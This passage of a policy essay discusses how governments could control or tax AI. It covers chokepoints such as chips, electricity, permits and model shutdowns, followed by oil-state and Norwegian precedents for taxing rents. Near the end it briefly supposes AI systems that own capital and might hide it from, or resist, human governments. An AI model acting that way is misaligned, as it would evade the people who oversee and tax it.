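| Advanced chips | Countries that design or make them | New computing capacity, while installed chips keep running | Renting chips in another country |
| Cloud services | Cloud companies and their governments | Particular customers' access | A provider elsewhere |
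| Electricity | Utilities and their regulators | Growth in one region, or all use if they cut the supply | On-site generators |
| Building permits | Local governments and voters | New sites | Another town |
| Model access | The developer and its government | One model, within hours | Another model |

Restricting chips or permits takes effect slowly because existing data centres keep running, but it affects every later model and agent, since they all need somewhere to run. Withdrawing a model takes effect quickly but affects only that model.

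Governments also don't always use the controls they have. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that extended export controls to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Kessler's bureau wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. But S&P Global reports that, as of July, the bureau had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

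Local voters have been more consistent. On 3 November 2026 Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) reports that opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

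Unlike the June order, these votes involved thousands of people, followed existing local rules, and had reasons that anyone could read. Higher household electricity bills were among the first signs of drift in the freight company example, so the voters were responding to something close to the problem itself. They could do this because data centres still need land where people live and vote, even if the centres need few of those people as workers.

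The votes are weak in a different way, because a developer refused by one town can build the data centre in the next county or in another country. If many towns refuse, building becomes slower and more expensive everywhere, which might reduce how much gets built. But developers could also build in the places with the least bargaining power, and the same agents would then run from there.

### A company that delayed itself

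Developers can also hold back voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company would continue smaller research projects and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable AI.

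Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

A large gap is plausible, though its exact size is uncertain. Rivals can keep training while Anthropic waits, and Anthropic's researchers can use the time to prepare a better training run. One developer is not a chokepoint if others can do nearly the same work. The delay could still be worthwhile, because Anthropic's stated aim was to make its own model safer, and six weeks of extra security work could help with that whatever its rivals do.

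A government could make the same delay much more effective by imposing it on every developer at once. The delay would also have to cover research between training runs and developers in other countries.

### Why the power may weaken with use

The June order worked because Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and run it on their own machines. Its developer can't switch those copies off, and a government can do so only if it finds the machines. A government can therefore withhold only the capabilities that the best closed model has beyond the best open one. When open models are nearly as good, a shutdown mostly changes which model people use.

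Open-weight models have spread quickly before. *Quantitative Analysis* cites figures from RAND, a research organisation, in which Chinese models' share of the global market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of DeepSeek R1's release. Running such a model for millions of customers still takes a lot of chips and electricity, so controls on those inputs should last longer than controls on models.

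Each use of the power also gives other countries a reason to escape it. After the shutdown, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Politicians in France and Britain called for AI that their own countries control. RANE argues that American limits on access could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Most countries can't build a frontier model soon, because it takes years and a great deal of money, but they can buy from more than one supplier.

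Companies have begun to prepare as well. Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026) describes demand for routers, programs that send each request to whichever model suits it. Companies want them mainly to control what their agents spend, but routers also make it easy to replace a model that becomes unavailable.

Easy switching between models makes a shutdown less disruptive for the public, so officials are more willing to order one when a model is dangerous. But it also makes the shutdown less effective, because the agents soon resume their work on another model. When switching is hard, a shutdown does stop the work, but officials may not dare to order one, as with automated traders.

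### A stress test for the sudden loss of a model

Brunnermeier expects dependence on AI to grow partly because people forget how to manage without it. Once drivers had satellite navigation, paper maps became hard to find and many people forgot how to use them. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, card payments failed and only cash worked. Several central banks keep emergency supplies of cash for this reason, and he argues that governments often have to maintain such backups. They can't easily do so when the technology is foreign.

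Brunnermeier proposes that central banks add a scenario to their stress tests, which check whether banks could survive a crisis. In this scenario, a widely used AI model fails, is compromised by attackers or suddenly disappears from the market. The test would check whether banks and payment systems could switch to a rival model, go back to an older one, and keep their critical functions running.

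The June shutdown was a mild version of this test because customers could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. A harder test would remove all of one developer's models at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, while a bank's agents were checking payments for fraud.

Central banks would also need to test the banks together. Each bank might pass the test alone by naming the same rival developer as its backup, and that developer might not have enough computing capacity for all of them. If a developer that handled 40% of the banks' AI work disappeared, the others would have to take on two-thirds more work at once.

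Brunnermeier also wants regulators to keep switching costs low, so that customers can move between developers and back to older models. He thinks they should act before a few companies dominate, because those companies could then use their political influence to resist. Because several countries rely on the same models, he expects that central banks will have to coordinate the tests and any rules that follow.

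### Stopping a system and redirecting an economy

In June the government objected to one behaviour of one model, and a new filter mostly blocked it. Drift would be much harder to stop this way, because no single model causes it. If a government withdrew the model that runs the freight company's agents, the lorries might stand still for a few days. The company would then give another model the same instructions and go back to hauling equipment to data centres, because that would still be the most profitable work. If the government withdrew every capable model, the hauling would stop, but so would deliveries of food and medicine.

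A chokepoint can help redirect an economy if officials use it to bargain. Commerce did this on a small scale. It used a list of approved institutions to decide who got Mythos 5 first, and Anthropic promised government testers early access to new models, help from its staff and a share of its computing. These conditions were about security, but a government could set others. For example, it could license large data centres only if their owners paid for the extra power supply or reserved some computing for hospitals.

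Officials would have to know what to ask for and check that they got it. They would also have to make a believable threat to say no, which becomes harder once hospitals, banks and the government itself rely on the same few companies.

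## Oil states and Norway: taxing and governing when income does not depend on workers

Governments may come to depend on AI companies for revenue as well as for services. They now raise most of their money from people who work and spend. If AI agents did most of the work, that money would have to come from the companies that run them or from their owners. Kulveit and colleagues warned that governments would then depend less on their citizens.

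Oil states are the closest precedent, because oil can fund a government while employing hardly anyone. Norway used its oil money to make nearly everyone better off, while in Equatorial Guinea the money went mostly to the president's circle. Countries that had strong institutions before the oil came have generally done better. But Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes, so its success doesn't show what would happen if it stopped needing them.

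### What oil money does to a government

Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country whose government relies largely on income from oil or similar sources. Rent here means income beyond what producers need to cover their costs and earn a normal profit. If a barrel costs $15 to produce, including a normal profit, and sells for $70, the other $55 is rent.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether this income makes governments less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that exported more oil relative to their economies were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and earlier political system. The pattern held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for crops. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and the money usually reaches them before it reaches the state.

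Ross found at least some support for three explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out jobs and subsidies, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can also pay for more police and soldiers. And a country can get rich from oil without the social changes, such as more education and more specialised work, that usually help people organise.

Specialists dispute the claim that taxation leads people to demand democracy. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found little evidence that it had ever done so in the Middle East, where heavy taxes had led to revolts instead.

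### The dispute over the evidence

Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it sold any oil, so we learn little about oil's political effect by comparing it with Denmark. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by comparing each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no sign that resource wealth made countries less democratic. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on resources had benefited politically or been unaffected.

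Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil producers fell behind other countries in becoming democracies only after about 1980, which the long record had obscured. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies also kept most of the rent from oil in poorer countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as those producing at least $500 of oil per person.

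Andersen and Ross also rejected the count of 45 countries as evidence. Many oil states did become more democratic, but so did most of the world, and countries without oil moved further toward democracy. Because the count leaves out countries without oil, it cannot show whether oil slowed democratization.

This reply is convincing on timing, but it may overstate how widely the effect applies. Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the harm is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic, and oil may have helped some new democracies survive. In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) pooled the results of earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy worldwide, though it varied a lot by region and institutions.

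In *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018) assembled better data on the sources of government revenue and found that oil harms democracy mainly by changing the mix of that revenue over the long term. This is the most useful result for thinking about AI because, if they are right, a country could have a large AI industry without the same political damage, provided its government still got most of its money from its people.

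Dictators have also used similar oil wealth very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 of resource rents per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt.

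### From the resource curse to an "intelligence curse"

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the theory to AI that can replace most workers. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect states to lose a reason to invest in people, because schools and roads would no longer bring in more tax from productive workers. Teachers won't stay in work if nobody has a reason to fund schools, even if parents still want human teachers for their children.

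Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to supply as large a share as oil does in those countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

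They expect AI to be worse than oil in two ways. First, oil runs out, which gives even a king a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. AI keeps improving, so it would not give rulers the same reason. Second, oil states still need human soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders, while a government with capable AI and robots might need far fewer of them.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. A government that owns an oil field gets the rent directly, but profits from AI go first to companies. The oil industry was similar before the 1970s, and Andersen and Ross found little harm to democracy in that period, though many oil-producing governments were also short of money then. Competition could also shrink the rent. An oil field stays valuable when a neighbour finds oil, unless the world price falls, but an AI model can lose most of its value when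 a rival releases a better or cheaper one. The profits might then go to whoever owns the land, electricity and chips.

Being needed doesn't always give people a say, either. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work and can't vote. An employer can send any one of them home and hire another, so each has little bargaining power even though the economy depends on them all.

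Most of the research is about why dictatorships with oil don't become democracies. The main worry about AI is that existing democracies will stop serving their citizens, and Norway is better evidence on that.

### How Norway taxes and owns its oil

Norwegian oil companies pay the ordinary company tax of 22% plus a special tax of 71.8%, according to Norsk Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system*. They subtract the ordinary tax before working out the special one. On 100 kroner of profit, a company pays 22 kroner in ordinary tax and 71.8% of the remaining 78, or 56 kroner, in special tax, for a total of 78 kroner.

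Companies keep drilling because the state shares their costs as well as their profits. Suppose a company paid only a 70% tax on profits and could deduct its whole investment at once. It spends 100 million kroner on a well and saves 70 million in tax, so it risks 30 million of its own. The well later brings in 110 million. The company pays 77 million in tax and keeps 33 million, a 10% return on its 30 million. Without the tax, it would have earned the same 10% on 100 million. Since 2022 Norway's special tax has worked roughly like this.

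The state also owns stakes in the fields and most of the shares in Equinor, the largest producer. Norsk Petroleum's *The government's revenues* forecasts the income from each source.

| Source of state oil income | Forecast for 2025, billion kroner |
|---|---|
| Taxes on oil companies | 373 |
| Direct stakes in fields and pipelines | 239 |
| Dividends from Equinor | 35 |
| Environmental taxes and fees | 9 |
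| Total | 656 |

Ownership therefore supplied about 42% of the money.

Norway puts this income into a fund that invests only abroad. World Ports' *Norway O&G Revenue Forecast Jumps 30% for '26* values the fund at $2.2 trillion, or roughly $390,000 for each Norwegian. Since 2001 governments have followed a rule that limits what they spend from the fund, on average over good and bad years, to its expected return after inflation. They first assumed this return was 4% a year. The Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026* records that they lowered the estimate to 3% in the 2018 budget.

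The rule turns a windfall into a modest permanent income. *The National Budget 2026* (2025), from Norway's Ministry of Energy, estimated the state's oil income for 2025 at 664 billion kroner. At 3%, that year's income supports about 20 billion kroner of extra spending every year after.

Even so, as the fund has grown, Norway has become more dependent on it. In 2026 the government plans to spend 2.7% of the fund, which *The Revised National Budget* puts at 12.6% of mainland GDP (GDP excluding the oil industry). If the fund lost 30% of its value, 3% of what remained would be only about 9.8% of mainland GDP. The OECD economist Hansjörg Blöchliger reports a debate in Norway about whether the rule needs a separate limit on spending.

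### What Norway had before the oil

Norway found its first big oil field in 1969. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, reliable courts and a press that watched the government, as the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points out in a passage that Drago and Laine quote. Holden doubts that countries without these advantages could easily copy Norway.

Other research supports him. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found that oil appeared harmful when they did not account for countries' prior institutions.

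One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway differs from a country like the Congo in too many ways for the comparison to prove that institutions made the difference. That is fair, but Guyana may eventually help settle the question. It is a democracy, much poorer than Norway, that began producing oil in 2019. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that oil has not transformed Guyana's politics as the resource curse predicts, though the harm may take longer to appear.

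Norway also had time to work out its policy. Parliament passed the special tax in 1975 and created the fund in 1990, but the first deposit came only in 1996, 27 years after the discovery, when there was still oil left to tax. A government that took that long to decide how to tax AI might find that the AI companies had become too powerful to tax.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska gives part of its oil wealth directly to residents. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties into a permanent fund. The legislature may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Since 1982 nearly every resident, including children, has received a yearly dividend, which was $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

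Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that the dividend had not lowered overall employment, although more people worked part-time. The dividend was too small to live on, so this is weak evidence of how people would respond to an income large enough to replace wages.

The dividend has been less secure than the fund. When oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 payment. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend had to be funded through the ordinary budget, like other spending. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, so each year politicians must choose between larger dividends and services such as schools, or bring back the tax.

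### Why AI profits are harder to tax than oil

Before the 1970s, governments struggled to collect their share of oil income, even though an oil field can't move, inspectors can count the barrels, and anyone can look up the world price. This was because the big companies also owned the ships and refineries. Andersen and Ross describe how these companies kept most of the rent by setting the prices that one part of the company charged another, a practice called transfer pricing.

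An AI company can do this more easily. Suppose a German hospital pays €10 million for an AI service. The company's German branch pays €9 million of it to a sister company in a low-tax country as a fee for using the model. Germany can then tax only the remaining €1 million, minus the branch's costs. A tax inspector who suspects the fee is too high has no market price to compare it with, because nobody else sells that model.

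Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman (2023) estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson argue that some of the data behind such estimates include the same profits twice, so the true figure may be much lower.

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, far below Norway's 78% on oil profits. If a subsidiary pays only 5% in one country, another country can collect the missing 10%. Many countries, including the EU's members, Britain and Japan, have since put the tax into law. But the United States objected, and in January 2026 the countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the main rules that let other countries collect the difference. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the exemption covers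 them. A country can still charge the minimum on profits that these groups book within its borders.

### How much revenue depends on work

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of output in the non-farm business sector at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The share was above 60% in 2000, so much of the fall came before AI agents. This measure excludes government, whose output consists largely of wages, so it is lower than labour's share of the whole economy.

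Federal revenue depends heavily on that income. In the 2024 fiscal year, the individual income tax supplied about 49% of federal revenue, payroll taxes 35% and the corporate tax 11%. Some of the income tax falls on dividends and capital gains, so taxes on work probably supplied around three-quarters of the total.

To see how a shift in income from work to capital would affect revenue, suppose the government taxes income from work at 30% and income from capital at 15%. If total income is 100 and 60 of it comes from work, revenue is 24, close to the 25% of GDP that all levels of American government together collect.

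| Income from work | Tax on work | Tax on capital | Total revenue | Capital tax rate needed to raise 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 15% |
| 50 | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 18% |
| 20 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 22.5% |

If labour's share falls by ten points, revenue falls by 1.5% of GDP, or about $450 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. An economy made 7% larger by AI would make up the loss, although the government might also have to support more people without work. Raising the capital tax from 15% to 18% would also make up the loss.

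So tax rates needn't be alarmingly high, even if labour's share of income falls to 20%, but collecting the tax would be difficult. If a third of capital income escaped abroad in that case, the rate on the rest would have to be about 34%, which would encourage more of it to leave.

Raising taxes on work instead would eventually fail. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, derive the most that such taxes can raise as a share of output:

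maximum revenue = s / (1 + ε × s)

Here s is labour's share of output, and ε measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, a tax on wages can raise at most 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, but only 18% when it is 20%. To raise that 18%, the government would have to take 91% of wages.

### Taxing what people buy

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, AI does most of the work but people still do most of the consuming. For this stage, they propose relying mainly on consumption taxes, such as value-added tax, and giving everyone an equal payment from the proceeds.

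A 25% consumption tax raises a $100 bill to $125, so $1,000 buys what $800 would have bought without it, whether the money came from wages or savings. The tax therefore works like a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. Unlike a payroll tax, it reaches people who live on capital.

A tax on the return to savings takes a larger share of people's purchasing power the longer they save. Suppose savings earn 5% a year and the government takes 40% of that return. Someone who spends the money after one year loses about 2% of what it could have bought, while someone who waits 30 years loses 44%. People then save less, which leaves the economy with less capital. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax ordinary returns on capital only as a back-up, if evasion or other problems limited the consumption tax. They would tax rents heavily wherever officials could identify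 them, as Norway does with oil. Examples include rents from land, radio spectrum, rare earths and unique sets of data, as well as monopoly profits.

They calculate that a consumption tax of 37.5% could replace all current American taxes. Their model ignores politics, which matters here because an owner who reinvests nearly everything pays little consumption tax while the business and its influence over government keep growing. Value-added tax also exempts what companies buy from one another. In the freight company example, where agent-run firms mostly supply other agent-run firms, a growing part of the economy would pay almost nothing.

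### Taxing AI systems that keep what they produce

Korinek and Lockwood address this problem in their second stage, in which AI systems own the capital and use most of what they produce for their own purposes. Taxing people's consumption would then raise little, so the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital. Korinek and Lockwood compare setting this tax to deciding how much of a growing forest to cut each year. Cutting more gives people more now but leaves less to grow.

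In the simplest version of their model, the best yearly tax on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. The best tax can be much higher if people care more about keeping their consumption steady over time. Korinek and Lockwood get 11% with plausible values and AI capital that would grow by 20% a year if it were not taxed.

The higher rate gives people about 2.6 times as much in the first year. But the capital then grows by only about 7% a year instead of 15%, so the lower rate brings in more after about 14 years.

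The model assumes that a human government can still take 4% or 11% from AI systems that own everything else, and that these systems don't hide their capital or resist. If people had that much power, they would already have solved most of the problem of steering the economy.

Politicians and researchers have proposed several more specific taxes on AI. Korinek and Lockwood sort them by what they fall on.

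| Tax | What it falls on | When they would use it |
|---|---|---|
| AI text or robot services sold to households | Consumption | First stage |
| Computing hardware and robots | Capital | Mainly second stage |
| Monopoly profits and scarce resources | Rents | Both stages |

They oppose taxing businesses' computing in the first stage because it would discourage useful investment. The Brookings Institution, which published the paper, discloses that co-author Korinek holds an unpaid position on an Anthropic advisory council and that the company had no input.

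There is also a case for taxing robots or computing earlier, to change what companies invent. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2025) argue that taxing technology that replaces workers can push companies to develop technology that helps workers instead. They conclude that this stops working once labour has lost most of its value, so a government would have to introduce the tax before then.

### Owning a share instead

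A government could also own part of the AI industry. A share in a parent company is a claim on its profits wherever it books them, so moving profits from Germany to a tax haven doesn't reduce the government's stake. Korinek and Lockwood also see shares as a kind of insurance. If AI does less than expected, the shares do badly but wage taxes keep bringing in revenue. If AI replaces most workers, wage tax revenue shrinks but the shares should be worth far more.

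To replace the $450 billion a year from the earlier example while spending only 3% of the fund, as Norway does, the United States would need a stake of about $15 trillion, nearly seven times Norway's fund. Buying shares at today's prices also gains nothing unless AI companies do better than investors already expect. Norway didn't have this problem because it already owned the oil under its seabed. A government could get shares more cheaply by asking for them in return for land, electricity or public money. The US government did something similar in August 2025, when it took about 10% of the chip maker Intel, largely in exchange for grants it had already promised.

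Shares don't guarantee income or control either. A company can reinvest its profits for years without paying a dividend, and its founders may keep most of the votes. A government that owned a large stake would also lose money whenever it regulated the company strictly. Norway faces the same conflict when it decides how much oil to leave in the ground.

Korinek and Lockwood also discuss giving the shares directly to citizens, a proposal known as Universal Basic Capital. Russia tried something like it between 1992 and 1994, when it gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up owning much of the country's industry. A law could forbid people to sell their shares, but they would then depend on the legislature to keep that law.

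### Who would keep the taxes and the shares in place

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, doubts that governments would keep sharing the income with people whose work they no longer needed. He explores an extreme case, which he calls a tail risk, where the owners of AI also have some reason to undo public education. He also says that AI companies could punish a country for taxing them by withdrawing services it relied on, much like a national strike.

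Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, a book that traces every large fall in inequality to mass war, revolution, state collapse or plague. They also expect competition between countries to hold taxes down, because a country that taxed AI heavily to pay for a basic income might fall behind one that didn't. Fear of revolt seems to have made Oman's rulers generous, but it may not help people much against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

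These arguments are strongest for dictatorships. In a democracy, people can still vote when they no longer work, and they may have more time for politics. Norway's spending rule has lasted 25 years, even though an ordinary majority in parliament could drop it and voters could have elected a party that promised to spend the fund within ten years. But those voters have jobs, and many belong to unions. Norway shows that people with bargaining power can keep a fund going, but it is weaker evidence that people who have lost that power could do the same.

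Whether a country sets its rules before the money arrives may therefore matter more than whether it chooses taxes or shares. Alaskans protected their fund's principal in the constitution before most of the money arrived, and the legislature has never been free to spend that principal. They left the dividend to ordinary law, and politicians have cut it repeatedly. People who want a lasting claim on income from AI would do best to secure it while companies still need their work and governments still need their taxes.
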